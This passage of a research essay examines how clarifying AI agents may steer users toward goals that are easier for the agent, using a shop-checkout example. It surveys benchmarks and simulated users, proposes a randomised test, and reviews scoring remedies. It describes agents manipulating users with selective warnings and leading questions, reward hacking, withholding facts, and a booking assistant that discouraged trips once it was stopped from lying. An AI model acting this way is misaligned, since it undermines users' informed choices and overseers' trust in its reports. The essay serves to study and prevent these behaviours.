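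Carroll, Chan and colleagues give a more obvious example, in which someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane tells him about recent crashes. The stories are true, but they leave a false impression of how dangerous the flight is.

Requiring the agent to mention every relevant fact would close this gap in principle, but no useful conversation could include them all. Some omissions also have innocent causes. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often assistants told a user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. This happened in at most 3% of answers when the assistant's stored notes about the user were neutral. When the notes recorded that she liked short answers, the rate ranged from 3% to 38%, depending on the model. If a shop owner has asked for brevity, an agent that tells her only about the button might be respecting her wishes rather than favoring the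 option that is easier to build.

The criterion can also be too strict. The agent might ask the owner, "What would another failure like this cost you in December?" This gives her no new information, but it may help her realise how much she cares about a lasting repair. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which tell smokers nothing new but don't clearly count as manipulation.

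### Does the change follow the agent's convenience?

Under a third criterion, a change is steering if the agent pushes in a particular direction because it is convenient for the agent, rather than because the user's situation calls for it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) similarly argues that detecting influence isn't enough to identify manipulation by robots that adapt to their users. Evaluators must also ask whose interests the influence serves, it argues.

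This covers the selective warning. Suppose owners value a successful repair at 10 and an unwanted button at 3. The button has a 95% chance of success, so it is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 to them on average. If the code is tangled, the repair is worth only 0.10 × 10 = 1, and the owners should switch to the button. If the code is tidy, the repair is worth 0.70 × 10 = 7, and they should keep the repair as their goal. An agent that responds to each owner's situation will discourage the repair only in shops with tangled code. An agent that gives every owner the same discouraging average success rate is serving its own convenience, even though the average is accurate.

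The criterion fails when the same change of goal suits both the agent's convenience and the user's situation. An agent scored on completion gains most by discouraging owners with tangled code, because switching one of them to the button raises its chance of success from 10% to 95%. Those are also the owners it ought to warn. We can't tell from one such conversation whether the agent would have given the same warning to an owner with tidy code. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current frameworks don't reliably distinguish between beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation, partly because similar interventions can serve different interests.

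The criterion also fails to cover influence that doesn't benefit the agent. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with one of three language models, which made no recommendations and left the decision to the user. With all three models, people's values still shifted temporarily toward a more personal focus, on average. Their ratings of the models were favourable and didn't reveal the shift. People might reasonably object to such a shift, but under this criterion it isn't steering unless the new values were easier for the models to satisfy.

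Whether a change of goal counts as steering depends on both its direction and the means used. An agent that tells an owner with tangled code her real odds and what the button leaves unfixed has helped her, even if the result suits the agent. If it tells an owner with tidy code only the discouraging average, it has steered her, although nothing it said was false. The hardest cases involve preferences that form during the conversation, because there may be no earlier goal to compare them with and no fact that settles which new goal is right.

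Even then, the agent can leave the user able to change her mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI delegate might act on a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. The shop's agent could deliver the retry button with a note that payments are still failing for an unknown reason, so the owner can ask for the repair next week. If it reports "checkout fixed", she may not learn that the repair is still needed.

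## How could steering be measured?

Researchers often can't tell from one conversation whether an agent steered its user or gave her a fair warning. So they have to compare many conversations with users whose goals can change, and record which goals the users settle on. In most tests of clarification, researchers instead fix the user's goal in advance and check whether the agent finds it.

### What current tests score

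Li and colleagues' SWE-Clar test has 100 tasks, each based on an Upwork job that paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client until it is ready to start work. The researchers then start two separate runs from the saved conversation. In one, the agent writes the software and scores 1 if the software passes every acceptance test and 0 otherwise. In the other, the agent answers about five questions on what the client required, and a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions.

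The simulated client answers from fixed requirements and corrects any wrong interpretation the agent proposes, so it would probably correct an agent that asked the leading checkout question. If the client agreed to the retry button, the agent would fail the acceptance tests, but its low score wouldn't show whether it had steered the client or honestly misunderstood the request.

Li and colleagues compare SWE-Clar with five other 2026 coding benchmarks in which an agent can question a simulated user. Depending on the benchmark, scores measure how much missing information the agent recovers, how good and efficient its questions are, how many of the user's requirements it meets, and whether the code works. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, separates details the agent could infer from the user's history from those only the user can supply, so it can check whether the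 agent asks only necessary questions. The leading checkout question would pass that check because only the owner can answer it.

The clarifying-question test in *HumanAgencyBench* ends even earlier. A simulated user sends one request with crucial information missing, the assistant replies once, and a judge model scores the reply. The user never answers the assistant's question, so there is no agreed goal to examine. Another test in the benchmark comes closer to measuring steering. The user states an odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and has to choose between that and an ordinary benefit like money. The assistant scores well if it respects the odd priority. This could reveal an assistant that pushes people toward conventional choices, but not one that pushes them toward whatever is easier for it to deliver, because neither choice is easier.

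A fixed answer can also favour the easy reading of a request. Some benchmark tasks used in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had several reasonable answers, and the official answer was the one that took the least effort. In a task about comparing shipping prices, for example, the official answer assumed that the parcel wasn't going to a home address, because a home address meant ticking an extra box. An agent that talked a user into the easy reading of such a task would get full marks.

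A few tests do let goals change. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a simulated shopper might want strawberry protein powder but be willing to accept vanilla, which she reveals only after the agent reports that strawberry is unavailable. The agent then gets full credit for vanilla. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) includes impossible requests, where the agent should say the request is impossible and ask for a revised goal or suggest alternatives. These tests reward an agent for changing a goal that can't be met, but they don't measure whether it would also change one that was merely hard.

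Some of *AcCoRD*'s other preferences come closer to that case. The same shopper would prefer a powder without genetically modified ingredients, but admits to being flexible once the agent signals that this is difficult. An agent that exaggerated the difficulty would get this concession, but only four-tenths of the credit for that preference. None of the benchmark's scores measures whether the agent's report was true. The results point to a different weakness, which is that agents often failed to negotiate a change that the user needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, scored 0.61 out of 1 on impossible preferences in travel tasks, compared with 0.88 on preferences that the user had left unstated.

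### Simulated users as test subjects

A developer could let a simulated user's goal change and count how often an agent changes it. The count would be informative only if simulated users were about as easy to sway as people are.

Many developers want a simulated user to hold firmly to its goal. For *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), people checked 120 conversations for "goal adherence", meaning that the simulated user keeps pursuing its goal without getting side-tracked. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure for simulated users who replay a real person's session with a new agent. A judge model marks "major drift" if the simulated user replaces the original goal or abandons it before the agent has tried. This measure would therefore count such a change as a fault in the simulator even if the agent had steered the user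 into it. Researchers could also run the same simulated users with several agents and compare how often the users drift with each one.

Simulated users can also have the opposite fault of being too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, people pushed back, while the models tended to change approach quietly. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

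An agent's job can be easier with simulated users than with real ones. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading models played the user. Two small models that hadn't been through assistant training made the tasks harder than real users did, lowering the agent's success rate by about 15 points. Because the tasks had fixed goals, these results show that leading models are too helpful when they play the user, but not that they give up their goals too easily.

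*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges, and mark any reply that changes their view. The study included 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. They agreed only slightly with the real posters, scoring between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

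The models also erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had changed a real person's view, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that hadn't. The same agent could therefore appear harmless with one simulated user and highly manipulative with another. All eight models also became more resistant when instructed to judge as an outside observer instead of playing the poster.

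In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users against a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition or its opposite. Repetition moved the beliefs of two ordinary simulated users further than GPT-5's arguments did, by an average of 0.076 and 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, repetition took a simulated user's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 barely moved it. They also built a simulated user with an explicit network of beliefs, and repetition moved its belief less than argument did. The comparison involved no people, but it suggests that a simulated shop owner might accept a retry button just because the agent kept mentioning it.

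Training a better simulated user won't necessarily solve this. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, raised the share of conversations that did both from 14.1%, for the best earlier simulator, to 46.2%. But staying on task meant conveying at least 80% of an assigned goal, so the training gave no incentive to simulate a person changing their mind. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, make simulated users less ideal by hiding some of their sentences from the agent, but keep the users' goals fixed.

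A simulated user can be rated highly and still be faulty. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users and tested whether three earlier evaluation methods detected them. Each method detected five or six. Two of the three missed a swapped goal and gave higher combined scores to users instructed to approve broken work than to normal users. The researchers' new measures detected all ten faults, but none of those faults made a user too easy or too hard to persuade.

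Simulated users can still help show whether an agent asks different questions when what is convenient for it changes. Measuring how far those questions shift people's goals requires human participants, preferably with goals of their own. The participants in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study instead acted out goals from a written brief.

### Randomising which goal is easy

The test described here is an illustration, not an established benchmark. Like the earlier experiments that randomly assigned which books were sponsored or which side an agent would favour, it randomly assigns which goal is easy for the agent.

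Suppose researchers recruit shop owners whose requests could mean either the repair (goal A) or the retry button (goal B). For a random half of the owners, the agent has full payment logs but can edit the checkout page only through a clumsy tool, so A is easy and B is hard. For the other half, the page is easy to edit but most of the logs are missing, so B is easy and A is hard. A finished repair or button must be equally good in both conditions, so that only the agent's effort and chance of success differ. After the agent inspects the software and talks to the owner, the researchers record the goal the two agreed on.

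The raw effect is

P(owner agrees on A | A is easy) − P(owner agrees on A | A is hard)

If 65% of owners agree on the repair when it is easy for the agent and 35% do when it is hard, the raw effect is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A goal's popularity alone doesn't produce an effect. If 80% of owners wanted the repair and the agent's convenience made no difference, 80% would agree on it in both conditions and the effect would be zero.

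But the raw effect overstates steering, because some owners will rightly give up the repair once they learn that it will probably fail. The researchers therefore need a comparison group of owners who learn the same facts from a neutral source. Before choosing, these owners could read a short sheet listing each job's chance of success, its likely time, and what it would leave unfixed. The researchers again randomise which job is easy.

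| | Agree on A when A is easy | Agree on A when A is hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After talking to the agent | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| After reading the neutral facts | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Remaining effect | | | 0.20 |

The facts alone account for 0.10, so the estimate of steering is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A negative estimate would mean that owners responded less to difficulty after talking to the agent than after reading the sheet, perhaps because the agent had played down the risk of failure.

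The test needs a lot of people because it compares four groups. With 100 owners in each, an estimate of 0.20 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.19, so the true figure could be close to zero. With 400 in each, the margin would be about 0.10.

The contents of the sheet determine what counts as steering. Suppose the agent quotes its average success rate to an owner whose tidy code makes success much more likely. If the sheet states the odds for her code, the effect of the misleading average stays in the remainder and counts as steering. If the sheet repeats the average, the researchers subtract that effect along with the effect of legitimate information. The sheet should therefore contain the relevant facts about the owner's case, whether or not the agent mentioned them.

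Even then, some of the remainder may come from good advice. Owners might skim a sheet but follow the agent's patient explanation of the same facts, and so respond to them more. The researchers could check this by testing whether both groups understood the odds, or by having a person with no stake in the result explain the odds in a chat.

The estimate can also be too low. An agent might get owners to agree on a repair but shrink it to a small patch, so the researchers should record the scope of the job as well as its name. It might also start on the easy job without asking, in which case the researchers should count the goal it works on. If it pushes some owners toward the easy job and others away from it, the effects may cancel out in the average.

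### Other ways to check

Before the dialogue begins, researchers could ask owners what they want. This would show which owners changed their minds, whereas the randomised test gives only an average. The question would miss preferences that form during the dialogue. *AcCoRD* includes the example of a runner who wants carbon-fibre plates in her shoes only once the agent mentions a pair that has them. Asking may also create a preference or make an owner stick to her first answer. Researchers could ask a random half of owners to see whether the question changes what they later agree to.

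Moore and colleagues asked people to rate a belief before the conversation, after each of the persuader's messages and at the end. A similar record could help identify which of an agent's questions changed an owner's goal. The researchers also had some people rate one claim while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats, to measure how much ratings change when nobody is arguing about the claim. But they warn that repeated questions can change how people respond.

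Asking owners again some days later would identify those who regret the agreed goal once they see its results. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, about half the people moved substantially, and they typically moved early and then drifted partway back before the conversation ended. But a delayed question would miss steering that lasts, including cases where the owner has adopted the agent's reasons as her own. It could also wrongly suggest steering if she chose well but had bad luck, or has since learned something new.

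Finally, outside raters who don't know which job was easy could rate how strongly each of the agent's questions leans toward the repair or the button. If the questions lean toward whichever job the coin flip made easy, they depend on the agent's convenience. This would also work with simulated users, because it doesn't depend on how the user reacts. The raters could be language models if people check a sample of their ratings, as 468 people did for *HumanAgencyBench*.

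Raters may overlook an agent that steers by leaving things out, since a question can seem balanced to someone who doesn't know the missing facts. If they are given those facts, they might work out which job was easy and no longer be impartial. They may also mark a fair warning as leaning because it favours one job. Their ratings also can't show whether anyone was swayed. The agent's attempts to steer are failing if its questions lean toward the easy job but owners' choices don't. If owners' choices lean that way even though the questions seem balanced, the researchers should check which facts the agent left out and which questions it never asked.

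## Which ways of scoring remove the incentive?

A developer who finds that an agent steers its users could change what the agent is scored on. Several known scoring methods remove one of the four conditions under which training rewards steering. Researchers designed most of these methods for other settings, such as recommender systems or factory bonuses, and their experiments didn't measure whether an agent steers a user's goal while clarifying it.

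### A goal fixed before the dialogue

The simplest remedy is to record the user's goal before the dialogue starts and judge the finished work against it. Under this scoring, the leading question in the checkout example lowers the agent's average score from 0.565 to 0.405, because a retry button counts as a failure for the 40 owners whom the question swayed.

CLEAT, the training method from Huang and colleagues, scores questions this way. At a given point in a conversation, it runs the rest of the task several times with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it would have anyway, which may include asking questions of its own. The value of the question is the difference between the two:

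value of a question = average score after asking it − average score after carrying on without it

The method uses these differences to train the agent, along with a small model that predicts which questions are worth asking. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On travel-planning tasks, for example, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative.

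In the checkout example, the same calculation still rewards the leading question. An agent that asked nothing and gave every owner a retry button would score 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 against their hidden goals. The neutral question therefore adds 0.565 − 0.285 = 0.28, and the leading question adds 0.405 − 0.285 = 0.12, because 30 owners resist it and say they want the repair. Training will discourage the leading question only if the agent also tries the neutral one and scores higher with it. CLEAT reduces the risk that the agent never tries the neutral question by testing two questions at a time where it can, and choosing one of them without regard to its predicted value.

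The protection also assumes that simulated users can be swayed. If a simulated owner with a hidden repair goal always answers the leading question with "No, I want the cause found", both questions score 0.565, so training neither rewards nor discourages steering. An agent that had picked up leading questions from the human writing it was trained on would have no reason to drop them, and it might sway real owners.

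A good result doesn't guarantee that the agent found out what the user wanted. On requests with missing information, Huang and colleagues' agent gave the right final answer 48.4% of the time but resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks, so it must have answered some requests correctly without fully clarifying them.

The method's main drawback is that real users don't have a hidden goal on file, so a company that trains its agent on live conversations, as Cursor does, has no recorded goal to score against. It could ask each shop owner what she wants before the agent speaks to her, but she might give the same vague request, or one based on a mistake. CLEAT must also replay the same conversation several times with the same user and goal, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do with real people.

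Scoring an agent against a user's initial goal also penalizes it when the user has a good reason to change their mind. Suppose that 10 of the 70 owners who want the repair depend on the payment plug-in that is about to be withdrawn. If the agent tells them, they choose the retry button and it scores nothing. If it doesn't tell them and attempts the repair anyway, it scores 40% of the time. Telling them lowers its average score from 0.565 to 0.525, so training would teach it to withhold the information. This is a small example of the lock-in that affects any system scored on people's initial preferences.

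A developer could avoid this by writing a conditional goal, such as "repair the cause, unless the plug-in is being withdrawn, in which case add a retry button". The condition has to depend on whether the plug-in really is being withdrawn, because if it depended on what the agent had told the owner, the agent could get the easier goal by lying. The developer also has to foresee each fact that might change a user's mind. That is practical for a shopper who will accept vanilla when strawberry runs out, but much less so for open-ended work. Huang and colleagues say it is not yet established how well their method works with real users and with goals that change.

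### Rewards for what a question reveals

Instead of waiting for the finished work, a developer could reward each question for what the agent learns from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this with a separate model, called a clarifier, that can step in with a question after the agent has used a tool. Its reward is

reward = (1/L) × [log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)]

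G\* is a written statement of the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. P is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the goal. The reward is positive if the exchange raises P, negative if it lowers P, and zero if the clarifier asks nothing.

The reference to the true goal is important. If a developer instead rewarded the agent for becoming certain, whether or not it was right, a question that pushed users toward one predictable goal would score well.

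The checkout example shows the difference. A scoring model initially assigns a 70% probability to the owner wanting the repair and 30% to her wanting the button. After the neutral question, owners give rambling answers, and the model assigns 90% to the goal they really have. After the leading question, they give a plain yes or no, and the model assigns 99% to the goal they named. The table gives the average reward in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

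| Reward | After the neutral question | After the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| For certainty about any goal | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| For belief in the true goal, if the scoring model takes answers at face value | 0.73 | −1.79 |
| For belief in the true goal, if the scoring model allows for leading wording | 0.73 | 0.19 |

Rewarding certainty gives the leading question almost twice the reward of the neutral question. Tying the reward to the true goal reverses the order, because the scoring model assigns high probability to the wrong goal for 40 of every 100 owners, and each of these errors carries a large penalty. The leading question scores better if the scoring model accounts for the many owners who say yes but would have preferred the repair, since a yes then counts as weak evidence. It still scores much lower than the neutral question.

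The paper also derives another way of writing the reward, which helps explain this result. Leaving out the adjustment for length, the reward equals

log [P(A | G\*, Q, x) ÷ P(A | Q, x)]

An answer therefore earns credit only if users with the true goal are more likely to give it than users in general. Owners who want the repair and owners who want the button both often answer "yes" to the leading question, so that answer does little to tell them apart.

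In tests on simulated retail and airline tasks, adding the trained clarifier raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked an average of 1.2 questions per task, compared with 2.6 for a larger model without this training. One of the agents succeeded on 17.8% of tasks with the clarifier and 18% when it had the user's full request from the start, so most of its failures had causes other than unclear requests. The researchers measured success and the number of questions, and the simulated users' goals were fixed, so the results don't show how the reward would affect steering.

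Like fixed-goal scoring, this reward can't be calculated without the true goal. It also depends on how the simulated user answers. To stop the clarifier from earning rewards with vague prompts, the researchers used a strict simulated user that reveals information only in response to specific, relevant questions. This could favor questions that steer the user. "What would you like to happen when someone pays?" might get nothing from a strict user, while "Do you want a retry button?" would get an answer because it is more specific, even though it suggests a goal.

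Information can also be useless to the agent. Huang and colleagues tested this by choosing which questions CLEAT tried during training based on estimated information gain, instead of their own estimate of a question's value. Scores were lower in all six settings they compared, and in two of them, on airline and telecoms tasks, scores were also lower than with neither estimate. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. A reward for information is therefore best combined with a score for the finished work. But if that score uses the agreed goal, the incentive to steer returns, and the developer must ensure that the reward for information outweighs it.

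### Blocking the path through the user's goal

Scoring could also ignore the causal path that runs from the agent's question through the user's goal to the agent's score. This path creates what Carey and colleagues call a control incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general method for ignoring such paths.

They divide the agent's surroundings into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example, and so might what a shop owner wants. The designers don't try to specify the right beliefs or wishes. Instead, they score each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

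score of action a = U(a, Z as it would be under the default action)

U is the usual score and Z is the delicate part. If the default is to ask the neutral question, the shop's agent is scored on whether its work meets the goal each owner would have chosen after that question. This gives the same 0.565 and 0.405 as a hidden goal. Farquhar and colleagues show that their method includes as special cases both the counterfactual construction from the theory of goal learning and the scoring of a recommender by a frozen model of its users' preferences.

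The paper illustrates path-specific objectives with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns the agent 1 point. A short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can shove the person into the river. An ordinary agent shoves the person and takes the short route, but an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one, because its score is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does.

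This agent still responds to where the person is, and takes the short route if the person falls into the river for some other reason. That flexibility would suit a clarifying agent, which should follow an owner who changes her mind after talking to her accountant. But the agent also takes the short route if it knocks the person into the river by accident, because it bases each new decision on the current situation. Over a long dialogue, an agent could sway an owner slightly without any incentive to do so, treat her new wishes as the starting point, and then sway her again.

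Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender with ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. It didn't stop the change, and preferences moved somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method makes an agent safe only if influence that nobody is aiming for is mostly harmless, a property the researchers call stability and consider hard to prove.

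Users' answers in a clarification dialogue are probably not stable in this sense, since the survey experiments found that wording and order can change answers substantially.

The other difficulty is working out what would have happened under the default. Once an owner has heard the leading question, nobody can observe what she would have said to the neutral one. Farquhar and colleagues explain that for effects lasting more than one step, even experiments can't establish the quantity their method needs, so designers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. They suggest three substitutes, which for the shop's agent would mean simulating each owner's response to the neutral question, using a rule for how owners' wishes usually change, or assuming that each owner's wishes stay the same. The last is the easiest, but it again gives the agent no credit for telling an owner about the plug-in.

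### Penalties for shifting preferences

A penalty leaves the incentive in place but tries to outweigh it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* adds two terms to a recommender's usual score:

score = engagement under current preferences + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under "natural" preferences

Natural preferences are those the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The weight ν₁ sets how much the score depends on whether the content would also have suited the user's original preferences, and ν₂ does the same for their natural preferences. Since nobody can observe these preferences directly, the researchers train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender.

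They tested the idea on simulated users by comparing recommenders trained for immediate engagement with others trained for engagement over time. The table gives total engagement, measured under each set of preferences.

| Judged by | Immediate, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Immediate, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
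| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender scored highest under its users' final preferences and lowest under their initial ones. The penalty reversed this. It also cut engagement under current preferences by 30%. The researchers call this cut slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree. The gains in the other two rows are less surprising than they look, because the researchers trained the recommender on those same measures. They also built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences.

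In the checkout example, a similar penalty would add a second score for how well the work meets the owner's original goal. Moving one owner from the repair to the button raises the agent's expected score on the agreed goal by 0.55 and lowers its score on the original goal by 0.40. The second score therefore has to count at least 0.55 ÷ 0.40 = 1.375 times as much as the first before steering stops raising the agent's total score. With a lower weight, the agent steers as much as it did before.

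The necessary weight also varies between owners. For a shop with tangled code, where the repair works only 10% of the time, moving the owner gains 0.85 and loses 0.10, so the weight would have to be 8.5. A single weight would therefore deter steering where the repair is likely to work and permit it where the repair is likely to fail. That is roughly the right place to permit a change of goal, but the penalty for a given shift is the same whether the agent tells the owner her odds or misleads her.

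A developer could penalise leading wording instead. Baldo and colleagues did something similar when training their counsellor, deducting half a point from its reward for each listed habit that appeared in a reply. The penalties worked on the listed habits. Without penalties, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose to about 60%. With them, it rose in the same way until a rule covering that habit took effect. A rule against unsupported claims about "most shops" might work equally well on that phrase, but it wouldn't stop a misleadingly selective warning. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found didn't prevent reward hacking either. As long as easy goals score better, an agent has an incentive to find ways of steering that the rules don't yet cover, much as the booking assistant began discouraging trips when a filter stopped it from lying.

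### Shorter horizons

An agent that gets no credit for later results gains nothing by steering the user toward an easy task. In the recommender simulation, training for immediate engagement did less harm than training for the long term, as the table shows. But the recommender trained for immediate engagement still pushed users' preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, because it showed people what they were most likely to choose at each step and their preferences shifted toward what they saw.

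Farquhar and colleagues examined a related remedy, in which recommenders swap users at every step so that none benefits from the changes it causes. Users' preferences changed more slowly at first. But swapping also made the recommenders more accurate in the end, and accurate recommendations reinforced users' tastes in this simulation, so preferences eventually changed more than without swapping.

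Short horizons also remove much of a clarifying agent's reason to ask questions. The developer could restore some of that reason by rewarding the agent for gaining information, as the clarifier's training does, but that again requires a true goal.

### Pay for ambitious targets

The remaining condition is that some goals score better than others. If the agent scored higher for a harder goal, it would have less reason to prefer an easy one. Employers have a similar problem when staff help set the targets they are paid on. Accountants use the term "budgetary slack" for the gap between what a manager could achieve and the lower target she persuades her superiors to accept. A clarifying agent that suggests a retry button is negotiating a low target with the shop owner, although she may not know they are negotiating.

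Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed a bonus scheme that Soviet planners introduced in 1971 to deal with this. Under the old system, a factory earned a bonus for meeting or beating its target, so its manager had good reason to plead that little was possible. Under the new one, the factory chose its own target, and a higher target brought a higher bonus if the factory met it. With the planners' provisional target and bonus set to zero for simplicity, the rule is

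bonus = β × declared target + α × (result − declared target), if the result reaches the target

bonus = β × declared target − γ × (declared target − result), if it falls short

The three weights must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ, so that a promised unit of output is worth more than an unpromised one, and the penalty for breaking a promise is larger than the reward for making it. Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the factory knows it can produce 8 units.

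| Declared target | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.5 × 8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 | 3.4 |

An honest declaration of 8 scores highest. Raising the target by one unit adds 0.5, but it subtracts 0.2 when the target is below 8 and 0.8 when it is above 8.

A manager who isn't sure what the factory can produce should choose the target for which

P(result reaches the target) = (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α)

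With these weights, the probability is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%, so the best target is one the factory is as likely to reach as to miss. Planners who wanted safer targets could raise γ from 0.8 to 1.4, which would raise the probability to 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75%. A manager who dislikes risk will declare a lower target than the formula gives.

Weitzman argues for keeping targets, though rewarding results alone might seem simpler, because planners need to know in advance who will produce what. A shop owner likewise needs to know in advance if an agent probably can't repair her checkout, because she may want to hire someone who can.

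Weitzman's analysis is theoretical, and he reserves judgement on how the scheme would work in practice. He mentions scattered reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding or applying it. He also does not cover what happens when planners use this year's results to set next year's targets, which gives managers a reason to hold back even under the new rule. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on his paper, extends the analysis to two periods in which planners adjust the provisional target to past performance. If a developer made the targets harder each time an agent did well, any agent whose training gave it credit across several rounds would have the same reason to hold back.

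The larger problem for a clarifying agent is that the scheme gets it to reveal how much it can do, while the dialogue is meant to find out what the user wants. The planners wanted as much output as a factory could reliably supply, but a shop owner may want less work than the agent can do. Suppose she wants a job of size 3, and the agent could manage 8. The agent earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for delivering what she wants and 4.0 for talking her into the larger job. It still has an incentive to steer her, but now toward a needlessly large project.

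The scheme might be more useful for getting honest forecasts. The agent could declare how many of every ten failed payments its repair would prevent, and the owner could then choose between the repair and the button. But if the agent is also scored on completing the agreed goal, it may still understate the figure. Declaring 4 instead of 8 lowers its bonus by 1.2, and it would accept that loss if the easier job were worth more.

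A wrong forecast can also go undetected, because if the agent declares a low figure and the owner chooses the button, nobody attempts the repair. The developer would have to carry out the repair anyway in a random sample of cases, perhaps on copies of the shops' software, and base the bonus on the results.

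## Which ways of running the dialogue limit steering?

A developer who can't fix an imperfect score can still change how the agent runs the dialogue. Researchers have tested few such changes on clarifying agents, so the closest evidence comes from markets where people rely on the same expert for both the diagnosis and the remedy.

### When the expert also sells the remedy

A mechanic who inspects a car usually sells the repair too. The driver can tell afterwards whether the car runs, but not whether it needed everything on the bill. Economists call such services credence goods, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists software among the examples. The expert can do too much (overtreatment), do too little (undertreatment), or charge for work they didn't do (overcharging). An agent that talks the shop owner into a retry button undertreats her, even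 though she agreed to the smaller job.

The profit on a remedy can affect the diagnosis. Dulleck and colleagues cite a study of Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe. It found that the profit margin on each drug influenced what doctors prescribed.

In their own experiment, 936 people played customers and sellers over 16 rounds. Each customer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the customer. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small one. The customer saw the seller's prices and chose whether to buy or to stay out and receive 1.6 points. The seller then learned which problem the customer had and chose a treatment and a price.

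The researchers varied two rules. Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the treatment actually given, so the customer knew what she had bought but not whether she had needed it. In theory, either rule is enough to get the customer the right treatment. Under verifiability, a seller can attract customers by setting prices that earn the same profit on both treatments, such as 6 and 10. The seller then gains nothing by choosing the wrong one.

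The table gives the results when the researchers matched customers and sellers at random.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings that led to a sale | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Big problems that got the cheap treatment | 53% | 60% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The liability rule worked, but the verifiability rule didn't. Sellers set equal-profit prices only about 4% of the time. Most often they charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, for profits of 4 and 2. Letting customers choose among several sellers increased trade and lowered prices, but it didn't make the market more efficient when neither rule applied.

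For the shop's agent, verifiability would mean accurately reporting that it had added a retry button. The owner would know what she got, but not whether her shop had needed something else. Liability would mean making the agent responsible for getting payments to work, regardless of which task she had agreed to. Its developer might count failed payments for two weeks and have the agent keep working for free if payments still failed.

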